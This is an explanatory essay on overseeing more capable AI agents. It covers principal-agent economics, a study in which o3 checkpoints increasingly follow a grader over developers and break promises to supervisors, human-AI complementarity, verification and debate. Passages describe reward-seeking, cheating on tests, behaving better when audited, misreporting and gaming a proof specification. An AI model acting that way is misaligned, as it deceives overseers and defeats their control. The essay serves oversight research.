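The same assumptions are at the centre of a dispute about AI. Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints, while people gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they really want. In his scenario, some of these systems seek influence for its own sake, and eventually people can't regain control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that this is a claim about agents failing their principals, and that the large literature on the subject doesn't support it.

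Hanson finds it plausible that losses to agents grow roughly in proportion to what the agents produce. If agents produced twice as much, people would lose twice as much to agency problems and still gain overall. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, results are noisy, an agent has no close substitutes, or agents can easily coordinate. They haven't found that smarter agents are harder to manage, other things being equal. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, which makes them in effect infinitely smart, and the rents those agents collect are still modest.

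Hanson also imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom. He suspects the child would be better off with more capable advisers to choose from.

The flood wall example supports Hanson up to a point, since the council gains more by relying on the engineer the more she knows. But the example assumes that both reason perfectly. The council calculates the ideal cap and correctly predicts how the engineer will respond to it. She knows more than the council but doesn't reason better, so the example can't show what happens when an agent outwits its principal.

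Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether this literature can settle the matter. After an extensive search, and after asking several specialists in contract theory, they could find only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. If almost nobody has modelled such a gap, the lack of results showing that smarter agents are dangerous is weak evidence that they are safe.

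They also object that nearly all the models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do. In an example they borrow from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it invents a catalyst that does so very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An economist could add such an action to a model, but the disaster would then follow directly from the assumption. The real uncertainty is whether such actions exist and whether people would foresee them. Models of delegation have a similar weakness when applied to confining an AI system, since they assume the agent can't leave the set of permitted choices.

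Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large rents, and he said it didn't. He worries about what AI systems might do with ordinary rents after accumulating them for a long time. If an employee saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, hiring him has harmed her, but a model of his wages won't include the shooting. People might even become richer in absolute terms while losing most of their influence over the future.

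Carlier and Davidson think the theory could help estimate how large AI agents' rents will be. More complex tasks and harder monitoring would tend to raise them. Competition might lower them, because a company can copy an AI system far more easily than train another lawyer.

Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that economists would have had good reason to fix their models if this omission had made the models badly wrong. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is different. This seems reasonable for AI agents about as capable as today's managers and lawyers. But the agents in Hanson's literature are people, and courts and police enforce their contracts. Experience with them provides little evidence about an agent that could outwit both its principal and those institutions. Hanson's monarch example does suggest a historical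 test, comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult ones.

Carlier and Davidson make the stronger case about what the literature can prove. The literature shows that a principal doesn't necessarily lose by relying on someone more knowledgeable. But it gives little guidance on an agent that reasons much better than its principal, and it usually treats the agent's aims as fixed.

### Training can change the aims

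An AI agent's aims come largely from training, so the gap between its aims and its overseer's can change as developers make the agent more capable. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries many ways of doing a task, a *grader* scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers hope the system will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards.

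As with Cotra's saints and schemers, the two look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, told them apart by making models believe that the grader and the developers disagreed. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

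The researchers had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained each version of o3 on them. One set described OpenAI's automated grader as preferring one coding style and the company's leadership as preferring another. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how far their style followed the grader's supposed preference. The styles differed only in trivial ways, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was better in itself. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and users, and between the grader and an invented European law.

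As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and the leadership, the models' choices changed much less. So the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority generally.

A fuller account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives figures for a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents had told one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and had told the other copy the opposite. These are the rates at which the models broke their promise:

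| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The 9% is less reassuring than it looks, because that copy believed the leadership wanted the task finished. It mostly kept its promise, apparently because it thought the grader would approve.

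Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on two models whose leanings they had reason to know, because Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fitted Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

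The evidence that the tendency grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. On some of those tasks the increase was small or uncertain. The tested versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Still, the grader's approval is a useful guide on almost any task, so other models could plausibly learn to follow it.

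This is like the town council hiring an engineer who has spent her career pleasing a building inspector. If the inspector checks everything the council cares about, the engineer looks unbiased, and the council may raise her cap after years of good work. Her bias appears only on a job where the inspector checks the wrong things or there is no inspection. A developer who gives an AI agent more freedom because it did well on carefully graded tasks could make the same mistake. To measure the aim gap, the developer would have to test the agent on tasks where what the grader rewards differs from what the principal wants.

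## Independent information: what a weaker judge can add to a stronger one

The town council in the flood wall example knew nothing about the river that its engineer didn't, but most overseers know something their agent doesn't. An emergency doctor may be much worse than an algorithm at predicting which patients will deteriorate, but she can see that one of two patients with identical records is grey and sweating. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes the general point that an expert can predict worse than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks.

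Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turned this into a method. They look for cases that an algorithm can't tell apart and check whether people can. They found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgement could still improve predictions in particular cases that they could identify in advance.

### One human against the AI

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A human reviewer answers the same questions without seeing the AI's answers and is right 70% of the time. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. The two also make their mistakes independently, so the reviewer does no worse on the questions the AI gets wrong. Over 1,000 questions, the results would be:

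| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 630 | 270 |
| **AI wrong** | 70 | 30 |

Suppose an AI and a human answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 90% right, the human gets 70% right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 340 questions, and the AI is wrong on 70 of those, or 21%. They agree on 660 and are both wrong on 30 of those, or just under 5%. One dissenting human therefore shouldn't overturn the AI's answer, which is still right about four times out of five. But dissent roughly doubles the chance that the AI is wrong, from 10% to 21%, and agreement roughly halves it.

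Whether this helps depends on what the overseer can do next. If he can only choose between the two answers, the reviewer is a waste of money, because the AI's answer is always more likely to be right. If he can pay for a laboratory test that shows which answer is right, he can test the 340 disputed questions and find 70 of the AI's 100 mistakes. Testing 340 questions chosen at random would find about 34.

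More reviewers can change the answer itself. When the AI answers "yes", it is nine times as likely to be right as wrong (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Each independent reviewer who answers "no" multiplies those odds by 3/7 (0.3 ÷ 0.7):

| Reviewers who all dissent | Odds that the AI is right | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 3/7 = 3.86 | 79% |
| 2 | 9 × (3/7)² = 1.65 | 62% |
| 3 | 9 × (3/7)³ = 0.71 | 41% |

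When three humans all disagree with the AI, their answer should therefore override the AI's, even though each of them is much less reliable. This takes a lot of work for a small gain. Over 1,000 questions, three reviewers would unanimously reject about 34 of the AI's wrong answers and 24 of its right ones, so overruling it in those cases would raise accuracy from 90% to 91%.

The AI may also be much less reliable on some kinds of question than on others. Where it is right only 60% of the time, its odds of being right are 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4) and a single human reviewer's are 2.33 (0.7 ÷ 0.3), so the overseer should follow the reviewer whenever the two disagree.

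Two judges can sometimes reach a conclusion that neither could reach alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare disease whose treatment is worth the risk only if the diagnosis is fairly certain. Suppose one patient in 100 has the disease, and doctors should treat anyone whose chance of having it is above 50%. The AI finds a pattern in the patient's records that is 20 times as common in sick people as in healthy ones, which raises the chance to only 17%. If the doctor independently notices a sign at the bedside that is also 20 times as common in sick people, the chance rises to 80%.

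### When both make the same mistakes

These sums assume that the AI's and the human's errors are independent. Suppose instead that both learned from the same textbooks and fall for the same trick questions. The AI is still right on 900 questions and the human on 700, but the human is now right on only 25 of the 100 questions the AI gets wrong. They disagree on 250 questions, and the AI is wrong on 25 of them. They agree on 750 and are both wrong on 75. The AI is wrong 10% of the time whether they agree or disagree, so the human's answers no longer help find the AI's mistakes, even though the human is as accurate as before.

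Reviewers can also share mistakes with one another. If three of them always give the same answer because they all rely on the same article, they provide no more information than one reviewer. An overseer who counted them as three and let them overturn the AI would, out of 1,000 answers, correct 70 wrong ones and make 270 right ones wrong, lowering accuracy from 90% to 70%.

Amin and colleagues study this error, called *correlation neglect*. For example, a doctor and an AI read the same blood test, and the doctor treats the AI's opinion as fresh evidence. In their model, when the AI and the doctor share a moderate amount of information, a weak AI can leave the doctor worse off than having no AI, even though its advice contains something the doctor didn't know.

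Overseers often don't know how much the errors overlap, so it is hard to find a safe rule for combining judgements. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider judges whose probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or no, unless it essentially always defers to the same judge, will do worse than the least accurate judge in some situations. This result does not apply to the example above only because the example specifies how the errors are related.

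In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who wants to use an AI without knowing exactly how good it is. A cautious rule can guarantee an improvement if the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, but if they tend to err in the same direction, the guarantee requires a better AI or a worse human. On forecasting and social science questions, Byun and Wilder found that people and language models did tend to err in the same direction. Telling a model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap in errors but didn't reliably remove it.

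### What happens when people and AI work together

Experiments suggest that people and AI seldom combine their judgements well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

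Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The margin of error on the 0.35 includes the earlier figure, so the shortfall hasn't clearly grown. Results were better when people and AI divided up the work, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

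Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* could show whether the human improved on the AI, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. In much of the earlier research, people also saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. In the example above, a human making the final decision would have to accept the AI's suggestion every time just to match the AI.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success at Google DeepMind by giving people only the questions on which the AI was unsure. *Complementarity* means that the human and the AI together do better than either alone. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged every sentence 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs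 that gave that verdict. Several people from an online panel, who had no special skill in fact-checking, also researched each sentence.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding when its confidence was 62% or less | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer from people was right 71.3% of the time. This is almost exactly the case in which the overseer should follow the human. Handing those sentences over to people corrected about 30 more answers than it spoiled.

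Jain and colleagues also tried nine ways of showing people the AI's work on the hard sentences. Only showing the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, reliably helped. When people saw the verdict together with the AI's reasoning or confidence, they began to share its mistakes and did worse than unaided people on the sentences it had got wrong.

The 62% cut-off probably makes the results look slightly better than they are, since the researchers chose it using the same sentences. In a later round, when the panel had more practice, one unaided person was right 82.7% of the time. Evidence from the AI no longer improved people's accuracy, and seeing its full output reduced it. Giving people the sentences on which the AI had low confidence was still more accurate than using the AI alone.

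Fact-checking may be an unusually favourable task, because the AI's confidence was a good guide to when it was likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a mixture of tasks that included spotting deception. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a study of that size. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so the researchers couldn't tell which ones to give to people, even though people seemed to have useful knowledge to add. They noticed attempts at manipulation and signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

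The largest study so far, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,957 questions of the kind overseers face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. Groups of three people answered 62.5% of them correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly. On 12.7% of the questions the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to believe would have scored 78%.

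The 78% is easy to misread because, on yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on half of the AI's mistakes. Someone who knew exactly when to trust the AI could therefore improve on it by tossing a coin whenever it was wrong. More encouragingly, the people were nearly as accurate as Sonnet, and their errors correlated less with Sonnet's (0.41) than Gemini's errors did (0.60). A few members of the public would therefore have been more independent reviewers than a second AI model.

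Nobody has yet found a good way to use that independence. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better party alone.

People corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when they saw its suggestions. Of the questions Sonnet got wrong, people answered 36.7% correctly unaided and 20.6% correctly when shown three suggested answers from Sonnet. With a different kind of help from Gemini, people's overall accuracy rose by two points, but they corrected far fewer of Gemini's mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect.

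In the earlier example, the 70% reviewer could become more accurate but less useful. If he starts copying the AI's answer on half the questions, chosen at random, he will be right on 800 out of 1,000 instead of 700, and a manager who looked only at his accuracy would think he had improved. But he will catch only 35 of the AI's mistakes instead of 70.

### Experts who can only rule things out

For some questions, no one person can check the AI's whole answer, but several people can each check a part. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such verdicts alone.

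The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one expert's field. For each question, the overseer picks an expert at random and asks only whether the correct answer lies in that expert's field. If the expert says yes, the overseer has the answer, and if not, the overseer can rule out one option.

Suppose there are four options, and the AI chose the ruled-out one on 10% of the questions where an expert said no. Each question has three wrong options, and the expert was equally likely to rule out any of them. A mistaken AI therefore had only a one-in-three chance of choosing the option that the expert ruled out. So the AI must have been wrong about three times as often, or 30% of the time, and its accuracy is about 70%. With *K* options:

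accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × share of answers that an expert ruled out

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the overseer needs more verdicts. If an AI is right 70% of the time on questions with four options, the overseer would need almost four times as many "not this" verdicts as full answers to estimate its accuracy with the same precision. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, the overseer would need 71 times as many.

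In a test on summaries of medical research, this method estimated an AI's accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% using full answers. Yin and colleagues also used "not this" verdicts to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones.

But Yin and colleagues generated the verdicts from answers they already had instead of asking experts, so their simulated experts never made a mistake. Real experts' mistakes could matter a great deal, because the formula multiplies them. With 16 options, if experts wrongly ruled out one extra correct answer from the AI in every hundred, the AI's estimated accuracy would fall by 15 percentage points.

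The method works well when an AI knows more fields than any one person. It helps less when the AI is better at cardiology than the cardiologist, because the cardiologist's judgment that the problem isn't the heart would then be one more fallible opinion to weigh against the AI's.

### If the AI can predict the reviewer

One critic of the DeepMind work argued that a good enough AI could predict a committee's verdict, because a committee of people is a physical system. The AI could then treat the predicted verdict as feedback, so the committee would never need to meet. The critic also thought that relying on real meetings would give the AI more opportunity to manipulate people, whose conclusions already depend too much on how someone frames a question or what they have recently read.

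If the predictions were perfect, the reviewers would add nothing to what the AI knew. Similarly, in Amin and colleagues' model, if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI working alone eventually beats any partnership.

Jain and colleagues argued that people would always have a special role because they are the authority on what people want. The critic agreed that human values come from humans but saw no reason why an AI couldn't predict them. Jain and colleagues replied that checking the predictions would require asking people. They accepted that people might have less to do if the predictions proved accurate, but they would still want to keep checking because values change and an AI could behave differently once it was in use.

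This reply seems right, but it turns reviewers into auditors who check only a sample of the AI's predictions. Suppose the committee decides 300 cases picked at random, and the AI has predicted every verdict correctly. The overseer can then be about 95% confident that the AI gets no more than 1% of such cases wrong. Reviewing 300 cases is very little work if the AI makes millions of decisions, but the confidence estimate assumes the AI can't tell which cases the committee will examine and behave better on those.

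Asking people also protects the overseer against an AI that correctly predicts people's verdict but misreports it. By asking, the overseer learns the real verdict, even though it adds nothing to what the AI already knows. Amin and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case, because it treats the AI as a source of information, not as an agent with its own aims.

### What overseeing does to overseers

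People may also lose their independent judgement even if no AI predicts what they would decide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

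Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Some describe reviewing as stultifying. Evidence also links long use of automated systems to weaker critical thinking and less ability to notice when something is wrong. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions.

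This evidence is suggestive, but much of it comes from people using AI for their own work, or from their accounts of how it felt. Brain connectivity is also a very indirect measure of the ability to catch an agent's mistakes. A better test would be to follow the same overseers for months and count the mistakes they missed. The DeepMind fact-checkers got better with practice, which seems to be a counterexample, but they were researching sentences themselves, whereas someone who approves an agent's actions all day may practise little except approving.

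*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also warns that training on reviewers' approval could make the problem worse. Tired reviewers are more likely to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent would learn to write more of them, and later reviewers would have even less reason to look closely.

The paper gives two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. A search engine gives people pages to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that they have to follow as it works. The agents will also probably change again before people have had time to adapt.

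Several of the paper's proposed remedies would help keep the overseer's judgement independent. Overseers could record their own answer before seeing the agent's, as the reviewer in the example did. They could regularly do some of the work without AI, and take turns so nobody reviews for too long. Employers could stop setting targets that reward fast approval. Some of these measures may be unpopular, since early evidence suggests people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

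Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the overseer finds them. This measures how often the human is right when the AI is wrong. An overseer who used to find 35 out of 50 planted errors and now finds 18 probably needs a rest or more training. But people can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, and a very capable agent may make other kinds.

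## Checking work one could not have done

Planted errors only test whether an overseer can spot mistakes that people already know about. Some kinds of work have a better check, which catches any mistake, including one nobody had thought of, and takes much less effort than the work itself.

Computers, for example, spend a lot of time multiplying *matrices*, which are tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns. Suppose an agent multiplies *A* by *B* and reports the answer *C*. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check it. The overseer tosses a coin *n* times and records the results as a list of zeros and ones, *r*. She multiplies *B* by *r*, and then *A* by the result. She also multiplies *C* by *r*. If *C* is correct, both calculations give the same list. Each of these three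 multiplications takes only about *n*² steps, so the whole trial takes about 3*n*².

Say *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct answer has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the agent reports 13 instead of 12. If the coin gives *r* = (0, 1), the overseer gets (6, 12) when she multiplies *r* by *B* and then by *A*, but (6, 13) when she multiplies it by the agent's answer, so she catches the mistake. If the coin gives (1, 0), she gets (4, 10) both ways and misses it.

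If an answer is wrong, at least half of all possible lists will expose it. When a column of *C* contains a mistake, changing only the coin toss for that column changes the difference between the two calculations, so the difference can't be zero both times. The probability that twenty trials all miss the mistake is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

The agent's intelligence makes no difference to this, provided the agent has to hand over *C* before the overseer tosses the coin. An agent that can predict a human reviewer can search thousands of bad plans for one that will pass, but it can't find a wrong matrix that will reliably pass, because every wrong matrix fails at least half the time.

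For decades, nobody could prove that checking a matrix product was fundamentally easier than computing it. Researchers kept finding faster ways to multiply, and many expected the best possible method to take only about *n*² steps. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that the best possible method takes about *n*^2.25 steps. When *n* is 10,000, that is a billion steps, against 100 million for *n*². Twenty trials of the check take 60*n*² steps, or six billion at that size, so they would take fewer steps than the best possible multiplication only for enormous matrices. But the textbook method takes a trillion steps at that size, so in practice checking is already far faster.

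### Proving the right statement

Few people could have produced OpenAI's proof. The manuscript is 111 pages long and relies on other new papers. OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A mathematician who can't follow the manuscript can still rely on what Lean has checked, as long as she knows exactly what that is.

Maier explains that OpenAI put the statement of the theorem in a short, readable file. The file defines what counts as a method of multiplying matrices, how much each step adds to the operation count, and what the exponent means. A tool called Comparator can then confirm that the Lean proof establishes exactly this statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. So the human has to read that file instead of 111 pages.

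She does have to read it carefully. The file allows only methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the theorem in the manuscript also covers methods that divide. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change it in most number systems. But the computer could not have shown this, so someone had to notice the omission and know Strassen's result.

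Proofs that no computer has checked are riskier. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts from the same collection, none of which had a Lean proof, after someone found a sign error.

In ordinary work, people can easily ask for a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a program that sorts customers' names, with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. The agent could supply a program that deletes all the names, and Lean would accept the proof because an empty list is in alphabetical order. The manager forgot to say that the output must contain the same names as the input. For many requests, such as a hiring procedure that treats applicants fairly, nobody knows how to write a statement that a computer could check.

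### Questions with a hidden coin

An overseer can also learn something by questioning an agent, even if it cannot verify any single answer. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them to her again and asks if he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

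Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an *interactive proof*. The friend knows more than the man does, but she doesn't know how the coin landed. He ends up confident that the colours are different, even though he can't see them and doesn't need to trust her.

Around 1990, researchers proved that a checker with limited computing power can use interactive proofs to settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class containing every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who would win a board game if both players played perfectly. But the general method turns the problem into algebra, and nobody knows how to do that with a question such as whether a contract protects a company's interests.

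### Debate

Shah and colleagues describe what good oversight of work like contracts would have to achieve. *Informed oversight* means the overseer knows everything the AI knew when it produced its work, and correctly approves of the result. *Amplified oversight* aims for this on one piece of work at a time. The overseer's feedback should be as good as it would be if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing that work and could reflect on them without limit. A person can't do this alone when the AI is much more capable, so other AI systems have to help.

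In their example, an AI writes a contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. But a second AI, trained to look for flaws, could point to a few bad lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether the criticism was right. The lawyer might then wonder whether the criticism was misleading, and want a third opinion.

*Debate* extends this exchange of criticism for as long as necessary. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. It works like this:

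1. Two AI agents see a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser equally.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear about Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers, because the outcome now depends on the passport. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single branch. If both agents argue as well as possible,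 that branch is good evidence about the whole tree.

The judge can do far less work than it would take to count the primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many of them are below 500,000 and how many are above. Those two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one must be wrong. Bob picks out a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in half again. After twenty halvings, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition at each step and whether that last number is prime.

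Irving and colleagues show that, if both agents argue perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can use debate to settle any question in PSPACE. A judge who examines a single agent's answer without a debate can settle only questions whose answers come with an easily checked proof, such as a completed sudoku. Researchers call that class NP, and most expect PSPACE to be much larger.

These results assume idealised agents and a judge who never errs on simple questions. With human judges, debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this is so as a question for experiment. They worry that people may believe whatever fits their existing opinions. An honest agent could then lose because its argument rests on a fact that both agents know but the judge refuses to accept.

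In their own experiment, the judge was an image classifier that they trained to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. When they chose the pixels at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. They then let two agents that could see the whole image take turns choosing pixels to reveal. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and the classifier picked the honest agent's digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

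The liar had to name its false digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer during the debate, the honest agent won only 74.4% of the six-pixel debates. The agents also couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like, whereas an agent arguing in words can make things up.

### Arguments too long to refute

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. Sometimes an agent knows an argument contains a mistake but has no practical way to find it.

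*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with very large numbers. A computer can quickly tell that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime. But if the number is the product of two huge primes, no ordinary computer can find them in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. But the rules require him to challenge a particular claim, and to pick the right one he would have to find a factor. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, but she can still make the argument.

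This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has come up in experiments as well as in theory. One solution is to make Alice write out her entire argument in enough detail for a human to check any part. This works for some questions but loses most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change Bob's task. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice (the prover) still divides her argument into claims, but Bob (the estimator) only has to estimate the probability that each is true. Alice then has to find a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low.

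Suppose Alice divides a bad argument into four claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither agent can tell which. Bob says that the argument is wrong and that each claim has a 25% chance of being false. These estimates are consistent. Alice picks a claim and divides it into four smaller ones, and Bob gives each of these a quarter of that chance, or 6.25%. After five divisions in total, each remaining claim has about a one in 1,000 chance of being false. When a human checks one, it is almost certainly true, and Bob's estimate was off by about 0.001. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains almost nothing.

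If Alice's argument is sound and Bob dishonestly gives it low probabilities, she can trace his errors, round by round, to a claim a human can check. The rewards increase each round, so she gains more by exposing him than she lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find good enough probabilities without using vastly more computing power than Alice. However, the computing power their proof allows him grows at least eightfold with each extra claim Alice may make in one round, so she has to present her argument a few claims at a time.

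The method also has trouble with fragile arguments, because Bob can defeat a correct one by expressing a little doubt about many of its steps. Alice's argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its claims don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some small ρ.

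For example, suppose eight of twelve studies found that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies support it. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, so *ρ* is 4. In a chain of twelve steps that must all be right, the chance of failure could be as high as 12%. If Alice can find only fragile arguments for a true conclusion, the judge rejects it. This is safer than accepting a false one, but it limits what debate can be used for. Long mathematical proofs seem poorly suited to debate, although Lean can often check them.

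An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability slightly differently. Three of the current authors found and corrected it. People who specialise in checking arguments can evidently miss mistakes in their own.

### Debate in front of real judges

Shah and colleagues review many experiments with judges, which have produced mixed results. Most used QuALITY, the reading test from the 2022 Anthropic experiment, and gave the debaters the text while showing the judge only short quotations. In two early studies, one or two rounds of argument by people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In a later study, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

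In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested language models as debaters, with people and weaker models as judges. The results gave some support to debate. They also tested *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right only half the time. *Confirmation bias* describes how, as the models in consultancy got stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate.

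In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using weak language models as judges. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not clearly improve on asking the judge the question directly. This is a serious problem for using debate to oversee AI systems that reason better than people. A debater can help a judge who hasn't read a passage by quoting the right part, but it is much harder to make up for a judge's weaker reasoning this way.

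Two other studies from that year trained the debaters. One had models argue about computer code before judges who had never programmed, with mostly negative results. The other trained models on QuALITY by having them debate themselves, which raised judges' accuracy by about 4%.

These experiments may underestimate or overestimate how well debate works. Shah and colleagues point out that hiding a text from human judges doesn't weaken their reasoning, so it doesn't reproduce the disadvantage they would have against a much more capable AI. Weak models used as judges do reason badly, but they may be too weak to follow an argument that a person could. Suitable tasks are also hard to find, because easy ones don't need debate and current models can't learn to debate very hard ones. Other researchers have begun to measure how the success of oversight changes with the gap in capability between overseer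 and agent.

Simpler kinds of help also have problems. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an AI trained to catch bugs in computer code, did better than individual people, but that a person working with it did no better than the AI alone.

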